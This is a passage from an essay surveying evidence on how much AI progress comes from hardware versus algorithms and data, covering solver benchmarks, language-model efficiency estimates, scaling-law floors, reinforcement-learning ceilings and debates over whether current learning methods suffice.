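Ordinary computing has a longer record of such comparisons than AI, although it concerns algorithms that people wrote by hand. The most quoted case comes from linear programming, the problem of choosing quantities (such as how much of each product a factory should make) to minimize a cost within fixed limits. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), made it famous. The report describes a production-planning model, reported by the mathematician Martin Grötschel, that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and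 better algorithms for about 43,000. *Big Problems With Big Iron* (2011), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, points out that the two factors multiply.

The figure of 43,000 is for one model, and wider comparisons give very different numbers. Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found that hardware became about 20 times faster over those years. Algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programs, and about 50 times faster when some quantities must be whole numbers. They warn that speed-ups vary greatly between problems and that these averages understate the progress. The averages leave out problems that the old program could not finish, because calculating a speed-up requires a finishing time for both programs.

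*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a benchmark of 1,892 whole-number problems on which solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, with hardware held fixed. That compounds to a roughly 700,000-fold gain, compared with 50-fold in the other study. The two studies cover different periods and collections of problems, so neither number can be taken as the overall contribution of algorithms.

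Michael Hippke's *Measuring Hardware Overhang* (2020) estimates how old a computer could be and still play chess at world-champion level with modern software. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hippke estimated that the modern program Stockfish could have played at the same level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, and that better software was worth about a hundredfold increase in compute. He also found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow machines than conventional programs do, so some of the best modern software would have been of little use to a player in 1994.

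Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers. A SAT solver looks for a way to set variables to true or false that makes a given logical formula true. The older method guesses values one at a time and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. Around 2000, solvers began to record the cause of each contradiction as a new rule to avoid repeating it. Fichte and colleagues ran six solvers, three from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

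| Formulas solved, average of three solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers of 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers of 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new computer. The two teams tie at 124 if we count every formula that at least one solver in a team could solve. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware in this field. However, they had picked formulas that were neither trivial for the new solvers nor too hard for the old ones, which made a close result more likely.

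The benefit of the new solvers depended on the computer, which suggests that algorithms and computing power are not fully interchangeable. Switching to the new solvers added 41 formulas on the old computer but 111 on the new one. MapleSat19, the winner of a 2019 competition, solved the most formulas of any solver on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Its data structures and its tuning for modern machines may be part of the reason. A plain version of the older backtracking method, written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, did not benefit from the faster hardware, solving 6 formulas on the 1999 computer and 4 on the 2019 computer.

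*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews this literature and concludes that algorithms have contributed about as much as hardware. That is a fair average, but it leaves out how much the value of each depended on the other.

### Yearly estimates for language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents (pretraining), then adjust it with worked examples, human ratings or practice on problems with checkable answers (post-training).

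Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to published results from hundreds of language models. They estimated that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, or 22,000 in total between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho collected them in a survey for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. They include one by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and one by Parker Whitfill and two colleagues.

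| Estimate | Gain per year | Stated range | Training covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 | 2 to 40 | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6 | 2 to 50 | Mostly pretraining |
| Scher (2025) | 20 | 2 to 200 | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho's own best guess in the survey | 10 | 2 to 50 | All training |

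Over five years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to a factor of about 240, and a twentyfold yearly gain to a factor of 3.2 million. The estimates hardly contradict one another because their ranges overlap so widely, but such wide ranges are of little use to a forecaster.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's figure is for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Later developers can copy proven methods, and they can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model BERT with only 3% of its training compute, an apparent gain of more than thirtyfold that leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Ho notes that distillation reduces the compute needed for a known capability but doesn't let the leading developer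 reach a higher one with the same compute. Takeoff arguments are about capabilities that no one has reached yet, so catch-up progress is weaker evidence for them than its size suggests. Distillation doesn't account for all catch-up progress, though, since some of the studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

The data are also thin. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. One method picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it, and draws a line through their training compute over time. With only a handful of models, the slope of that line can take almost any value. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A line through just these two models implies that algorithms become 5^12, or about 244 million, times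 more efficient per year.

The alternative is a statistical model with more assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any date, which he now calls "clearly false". Whitfill argued that this error could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower. Ho said this could be "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper.

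Benchmark scores may exaggerate progress because developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. On the other hand, the estimates miss most of the improvement in post-training, for which there are hardly any public compute figures. Ho and a colleague estimated that the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, brought a one-time gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. These models also need much more inference compute.

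Ho still believes that the gain is several-fold a year, partly because quite different methods agree on it. The open model gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad test of knowledge, which also implies a 2- to 5-fold gain per year. Models of self-improvement use such rates as an input, so their results are uncertain too.

### Progress in algorithms or in data

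These methods measure algorithmic progress only indirectly, as whatever improvement is left after accounting for compute. The researcher Beren Millidge objects to calling that remainder "algorithmic progress" and argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of it came from better training data. Early language models were trained on barely filtered web pages, while current ones are trained on carefully selected text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks on which people will judge the result. Companies pay heavily for such data, and Surge AI, one supplier, had more than a billion dollars in revenue. Millidge does see real algorithmic change in the most recent years, such as in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and in the rules that adjust a model during training. But he says that even the success of reinforcement learning is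 due in large part to data, because a model has to be good enough to succeed sometimes before rewards can teach it anything.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text dataset. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, with up to 10^19 FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7.

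Changing both together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains, 12.0 and 3.7, would give 44.

Patel and Han warn against reading their result as proof that work on models was unimportant. Much of that work made it possible to use larger computing budgets, by keeping training stable and fitting big models onto many processors. Experiments with small models can't measure that benefit. Small models may also benefit more from careful data selection, because bad text takes up some of their limited capacity, while a large model can absorb nearly everything. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering data helped at small computing budgets but not at large ones, so the gains from better data can also depend on scale.

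If a developer improves a model by training it on better text, the learning algorithm remains as inefficient as before. A threefold or tenfold yearly gain that comes largely from data therefore doesn't measure how fast people find better learning algorithms. Most of the datasets in the experiment were also selected from the same web crawl, and selecting from a fixed stock of text can improve the data only so far.

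### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

Gundlach and colleagues held the training text fixed and tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain of 2012–2023 one known invention at a time.

They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a working system with an older or simpler version to see how much worse the system performs. Their test model was a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They measured performance by the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. For each version, they recorded the compute needed to bring the loss down to 5.3.

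The gains were small. A newer method of encoding each word's position in the text gave a factor of 1.44, and a newer formula inside each layer gave 1.17. Moving the step that keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range gave 1.87. AdamW, a variant of the now standard Adam rule for turning errors into adjustments, gave 1.67 over the older rule. Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training changed the result by less than 5%.

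Even these numbers are too high when combined. Multiplying the gains from each change made to the transformer since 2017 gives a factor of 3.55, but when the team reversed all the changes at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in its own car because the parts around it don't fit, so swapping one part at a time makes each improvement look more valuable than it was.

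Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. A transformer can directly use any earlier token within its window. To reach a loss of 5.3, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than an LSTM. The team did not test mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each token), better data, or better ways of cutting text into tokens. Adding published estimates for these three brings the total gain to a factor of about 76, which is 290 times too small.

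The scaling runs suggest an explanation. The team trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers with components from around 2017, all in a range of sizes up to 20 or 30 million parameters. They fitted a scaling law to each family, which is a formula that gives a model's error as a function of its size, data or, in this case, compute. After subtracting 1.9 for the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, they found:

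- Modern transformer: 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)
- Retro transformer: 74.9 × *C*^(−0.089)
- LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the inventions that separate them mostly shift the curve sideways. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, as in the worked example above, so its disadvantage grows with compute. To reach a removable loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

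The second scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how developers divide additional compute between more parameters and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of the increase into parameters, which would grow as *C*^0.73, where *C* is compute, while the text grew only as *C*^0.27. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, whose model was called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla formula as correct and calculated how much compute the Kaplan rule would waste. By their equation, the value of the correction grows with scale, from a factor of about 1.2 in compute at 10^20 FLOP to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023. At 10^25 FLOP the factor would be more than 40. The calculation assumes that developers followed each rule in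 its time, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

For 2023, the transformer contributes a factor of 352 under the Kaplan rule, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6, including an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts. The product is about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 per year. Because the factors multiply, their shares are computed on logarithms. The two scale-dependent improvements, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the transformer alone for 72%. The product falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain some of the gap, since testing every model on the same kind of text it trained on misses most of the effect of better data.

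The total is much less certain than the pattern. The experiments reached roughly 10^17 FLOP, and the result for 2023 is for a scale about 100,000 times larger. The total therefore depends heavily on the gap between two fitted exponents, 0.093 and 0.067. Making the gap 25% smaller or larger gives a range of 485 to 35,860 if the curves are held in place at 10^16 FLOP, and 17 to 2.16 million if they are not. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, twice the current one, and both Ho's survey and Forethought quote figures from an earlier version that are higher than the current ones.

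The statistical error of the fits is at most 0.001 on each exponent, so a more likely source of error is uneven tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Someone who tuned LSTMs with equal care at every size might find a better exponent. In a similar case, people long thought the older adjustment rule was inherently worse than Adam for transformers, but a recent study found settings that nearly close the gap.

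The Kaplan rule went wrong partly because it was extrapolated from models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate from small models, so their estimate could be wrong for the same reason. Their final experiments took three days on eight processors of a type introduced in 2017. Still, the transformer's advantage grows within the range they measured, and the two scale-dependent improvements account for most of the gain across the 25% variations. I would not use the 3,360 figure in a forecast, but the finding that a few inventions gained most of their value from growing computing budgets looks fairly solid.

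### What becomes of "hardware or algorithms?"

When algorithmic improvements depend on scale, there may be no single correct way to divide the gains between hardware and algorithms. Suppose a developer moves from the old algorithm in the worked example at compute *C* to the new one at a million times *C*. This is equivalent to running the old algorithm with about 16 million times as much compute. If the hardware came first, it contributed a factor of a million and the new algorithm contributed a factor of about 16. If the algorithm came first, it contributed nothing at *C*, and the hardware then contributed the full factor of 16 million. Both accounts are correct because the extra factor of 16 requires both the new algorithm and the additional compute.

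The same ambiguity affects yearly rates. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that are identical except that each is trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Nothing new is invented in this example after the first model, so steady exponential growth in measured efficiency doesn't prove that new ideas are arriving steadily.

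The value of algorithmic progress also depends on the size of the compute budget. A decade of progress was worth a factor of thousands at the largest budgets, but at 10^16 FLOP it may have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 expected from Moore's law over the same period.

Arguments for a fast takeoff often depend on what would happen if the amount of hardware stayed fixed and only algorithms improved. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that scale dependence can shift the forecast for that case in either direction.

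The argument for a lower forecast is that the historical rate of efficiency improvement includes gains that came from growing compute budgets. Using the earlier version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 with budgets growing as they actually did, but would have doubled only about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of that slower progress came from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. The true dependence on scale may be even stronger. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute. They disagree widely about its size, with one putting it at 7 for 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20 for 10^20 FLOP.

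The same evidence can also support a higher forecast. If different algorithms become worthwhile at different budgets, the improvements found at 10^20 FLOP are a poor sample of those available at 10^27 or 10^32. Each rise in compute may make new improvements possible, and researchers could then spend a long time exploring them without more hardware. The improvements would also be easier to notice. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM on a modern budget, but on a small one a careful researcher might have missed the difference. Forethought suggests that there may be more room for algorithmic progress at larger scales, just as there is more to gain from organizing 10,000 people well than from organizing ten.

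The lower forecast relies on indirect measurements from small models, while the higher one depends on undiscovered algorithms at computing budgets nobody has yet used. The higher forecast still weakens the lower one, because slow discovery at 10^18 FLOP is evidence about larger budgets only if the supply of undiscovered algorithms is similar there.

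## How far computing power takes a given learning algorithm

Even without looking for better learning algorithms, a laboratory can apply more compute to the one it has. Forecasts of a takeoff from hardware growth alone depend on the resulting gains continuing up to human-level AI and beyond. Researchers have measured these gains for language models, and in several cases they can estimate where the gains would stop.

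### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for relying on compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use computation win in the end "by a large margin". He argues that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, so they build their own knowledge of the problem into the program. This helps for the length of a project, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and someone with a simpler method that can use a bigger machine overtakes them.

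Rich Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" are games, speech and vision. Deep search beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods defeated programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

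The thesis of Sutton's essay is about which algorithms to work on, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that algorithms don't matter much. Sutton names two kinds of method that keep improving as compute grows, search and learning. A hand-written rule for recognizing a phoneme, by contrast, gives the same answer on a machine a thousand times faster.

The essay also doesn't establish how well any given general method will work. The LSTM is as general a learner as the transformer but improves less with each increase in compute. Modern vision networks still contain some built-in knowledge, such as convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image. Because Sutton chose contests that general methods eventually won, his examples don't show how often such methods stop improving.

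Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled in 2024 that around 2011 progress had seemed to depend on better ideas, and he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. In 2020, he saw that GPT-3 improved on many practical tasks if one simply trained a larger version. He said better algorithms had become "a bonus, not a necessity", though he added that this might not last forever. His recollection fits Moravec's view that hardware sets the pace of progress, but only for the period after researchers had a learning algorithm that could use the hardware.

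### The floor under a scaling law

For language models the most widely used scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper in which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced Chinchilla. It gives the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters after training on *D* tokens:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

The constant *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove. *A*/*N*^*a* is the loss added because the model is too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the loss added because there is too little text to learn them from. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

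Training takes roughly 6*ND* FLOP, so a laboratory can spend extra compute on a larger model, on more text, or on both. If it has no more text, it can only increase *N*, which shrinks the second term toward zero and brings the loss closer to *E* + *B*/*D*^*b*. As long as the formula holds, more hardware cannot reduce the loss below that value.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies two sets of constants to it, one from the original 2022 fit and one from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse.

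| | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable part of text, *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Cost of having only 70 billion parameters | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Cost of having only 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Floor with unlimited parameters, same text | 1.836 | 1.892 |

On the corrected fit, a model ten times as large, trained on the same text with ten times the compute, would have a loss 0.045 lower. Another tenfold increase in size and compute would lower the loss by 0.020, and all further increases combined would lower it by only 0.016. With ten times as much text, the limit that the loss approaches as the model grows would be 0.043 lower.

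These historical constants are for one kind of model and one collection of text, and they can't be applied to current systems. The formula is also more reliable for balancing parameters and text than for predicting losses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the recommended balance, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the predicted losses became less accurate as models' compute moved further from that of the models used to fit the formula. The loss floor is a prediction for infinite size, so it is as far from those models as an extrapolation can be.

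Even an exact value for the floor would not show how capable a model can become. At a loss of 1.974, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token is about 14%, compared with about 15% at the floor. The formula does not relate that difference to the ability to prove a theorem or run a laboratory.

### Fixed data and unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested what happens near such a floor. They cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold. To imitate a future in which text is scarce and compute is plentiful, they used only 200 million tokens and set no limit on compute.

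The researchers started with the standard recipe of training larger models and passing over the same text several times. Past a certain point, both changes made the models worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, even after the team tuned the number of passes for each. The models were overfitting, or memorizing details of the training text that didn't help with new text. The lowest loss from this recipe was 3.75.

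They first increased weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step and so discourages memorizing. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. The loss then fell steadily with model size, following 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02, where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss on this curve is within 0.04 of its limit of 3.43, so larger models would lower it very little further.

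The second improvement was to train several models on the same text, each from a different random start, and average their predictions. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters already beat the 3.43 that a single model would approach at infinite size. One explanation is that each model learns different patterns from the text.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Text the standard recipe would need to match it |
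|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 (extrapolated limit) | 458 million |
| Strong weight decay and averaging | 3.17 (extrapolated limit) | 1.03 billion |

The lowest figure is extrapolated twice, first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The measured gains are smaller but similar in kind. Five averaged models of 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times the text. The advantage held with up to 1.6 billion tokens of text, the largest amount tested, which is thousands of times less than leading developers use.

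The compute-equivalent gain is undefined here, because with 200 million tokens the standard recipe never reaches a loss of 3.43. The changes that got past its limit were simple, and one of them, averaging models, is decades old. Few developers had a reason to use them while fresh text was plentiful. They also need less computing power than it seems, because the team could distil eight models into one with 300 million parameters and keep 83% of the benefit.

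Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much a repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one. In their formula, repeating a text of *D* tokens any number of times adds at most the equivalent of *R*\* × *D* fresh tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, *R*\* is about 19 for a model of 14 million parameters and about 4 for one of 600 million. Larger models learn more from each pass, so repetition stops helping them sooner.

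They also tried paraphrasing the text with another language model, which helped small models most. By extrapolation, it would not help models with 7 billion parameters or more. The paraphrasing model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so a better one might help more.

In that formula, repeating text eventually stops helping but never does harm. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the amount of text. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla formula recommends 700 million parameters and 10 passes through the text, while theirs recommends 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. When they trained both models, the smaller had a perplexity of 20.4 and the larger 17.7. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally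 likely possible next tokens, so lower is better. Strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%, in line with what Kim and colleagues had found.

So the floor depends on the training recipe as well as the text. A forecaster who extends one recipe's curve will underestimate what the same data could support with a better algorithm.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning partly avoids the shortage of text, because the model produces its own practice material. It writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studies how this kind of training responds to compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters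 and mathematics problems with checkable answers. The researchers held back 1,000 of these problems for testing.

They described each training run by a curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*M* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*H*/*C*)^*s*).

*R* is the share of test attempts that succeed after training with compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share before training. *M* is the ceiling on *R*, *H* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *s* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *s* = 2, a run has made 80% of its possible gain at twice *H* and 99% at ten times *H*. A better method can raise *M* or approach the same *M* with less compute.

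| Change to the training method | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| More exact arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A newer rule (CISPO or GSPO) for turning rewards into adjustments | Much higher ceiling |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More problems per training step | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Writing answers and training on them continuously, side by side | Similar ceiling, reached much sooner |
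| Different ways of rescaling the rewards | Little difference |

The first row shows a large effect from a small change. One set of programs generates the model's answers and another trains the model on them, and rounding made the two compute slightly different values for the model's probabilities. If the fitted curves are right, the model would have reached only 52% with the old rounding, even with unlimited compute.

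The team then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and removed them one at a time in runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, hardly any single choice changed the ceiling. Going back to the older adjustment rule gave a similar ceiling but lowered *s* from 2.01 to 1.77. The exact arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped a larger one. So a change that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe can end up raising only the speed of a strong one. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of dependence between the parts of the transformer.

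ScaleRL's performance was predictable. Curves fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely matched its results up to 100,000. Such predictions are useful because some methods that looked better with less compute levelled off at lower performance.

But finding the ceiling takes long runs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that the curve flattens only late, and that before then a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits just as well. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The straight line better predicted the run on mathematics, while the curve that levels off better predicted the run on mathematics and programming. The two would give very different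 forecasts for 100 times more compute.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

A low ceiling would make sense if reinforcement learning only made a model more consistent at what it could already do. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

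If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1.6% with 16 attempts and 64% with 1,024. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which training raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt but left unchanged or lowered the share solved within many attempts. The likely reason it gives is that when every attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful answer to reinforce, and those are the problems on which the model most needs to learn something new.

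*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can still create new abilities by making a model better at individual steps through practice on problems it can already solve. For example, if a problem takes ten independent steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If practice raises the chance to 90% per step, it solves the problem 35% of the time.

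Cheng and colleagues found that training reduced the number of problems a model could solve in many attempts on one test, but increased it on another. After training on 48,000 mathematics problems, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family did better at its first attempt on a 2024 mathematics competition, but solved fewer of the problems within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that it had rarely solved before, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The average number of strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy absent from 16 answers it gave before the training, but 16 are too few to show that the strategy was new.

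Shen and colleagues trained models on human chess games, then had them practise on puzzles through reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, this mostly strengthened moves the model was already likely to choose. On hard ones, it sometimes strengthened correct moves the model had almost never chosen, and sometimes strengthened wrong ones. Models trained on more human games also improved faster with practice.

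The word "new" makes the two sides seem to disagree more than they do. Both accept that learning by practice requires an occasional success, and that finding the first one takes about 1/*p* attempts, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. More compute makes it practical to learn from successes that come once in a million attempts instead of once in a thousand. If a discovery would come once in 10^30 attempts, a million-fold increase in compute makes no practical difference, and progress depends on first raising *p*, for example through better pretraining, easier intermediate problems or a different algorithm.

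### Learning from little experience

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learning algorithm needs to reach a given level of skill. People are far more sample-efficient than language models. The organizers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Alibaba reports training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 270,000 times as much. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, which is close to a childhood's worth, but their best models are nowhere near a teenager's command of language. A fivefold gain in data efficiency closes only a small part of the gap between models and people.

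The comparison is unfair to the models in one way, because Qwen3 learned facts about far more subjects, in far more languages, than any teenager knows. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, objects that the comparison also leaves out what children see. At about two megabytes per second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, about as many as 36 trillion tokens of text contain. But blind children learn to talk too, so sight can't be what lets people learn language from so few words.

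Generalization is success on cases that differ from the training examples. It is closely related to sample efficiency, because a learner that generalizes widely needs fewer examples of each kind. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing old skills. People do this throughout their careers, but developers usually release a language model with its parameters fixed. The model can still use notes and the text in its current window.

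A model can be trained further, but this can damage what it already knows. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved mathematics results in both models they tested, while results in other subjects rose on some tasks and fell on others. When they trained Google's Gemma 3 to imitate worked solutions written by a Qwen model, it got worse at every kind of task outside mathematics. Their explanation is that training favours the strategies that work on the practice problems and suppresses others, including some that different tasks need.

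How much poor sample efficiency matters depends on how quickly a learner can gain experience. In chess, programming and much of mathematics, a computer can generate and check millions of attempts, so compute makes up for the inefficiency. In drug trials or the management of a company, each attempt takes months. AI research lies somewhere between, because a laboratory can run many small experiments but sees the results of only a few full-sized training runs a year.

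### Whether today's learning algorithms are enough

Yann LeCun has called language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026). He expects human-level AI to need systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also expects a new paradigm, modelled more closely on how the brain learns.

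Some of LeCun's more specific claims have proved wrong. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example that when someone pushes a table, an object resting on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within little more than a year.

In lectures in 2023 he argued that models that write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a chance *e* of leading outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. But Khatri and colleagues found that allowing longer answers raised the ceiling. The formula assumes a model can never recover from a mistake, whereas reasoning models often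 go back and correct their mistakes.

Sutton also criticizes language models. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he said that they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as another instance of the bitter lesson. Shen and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself without imitating human games, as the model for this view. They explain that nobody trains language models this way from the start because a model choosing at random among so many possible answers would almost never earn a reward. Reinforcement learning for language models therefore still depends on the imitation that Sutton wants to replace.

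Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended the opposite view on the same podcast in February 2026. He has held since 2017 that clever techniques matter little compared with a few ingredients, mainly compute, the quantity and quality of data, training time, and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement as the system grows. He doubts that the lack of continual learning will be a serious barrier, because broad training and a long context window may largely substitute for it. His list includes more than hardware, though, since the objective is part of the learning algorithm.

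François Chollet has tried to make the disagreement testable. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and warned that developers can make a system skilled at any one task by giving it enough training data. Each of his ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that connects the grids in each pair. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles should help little.

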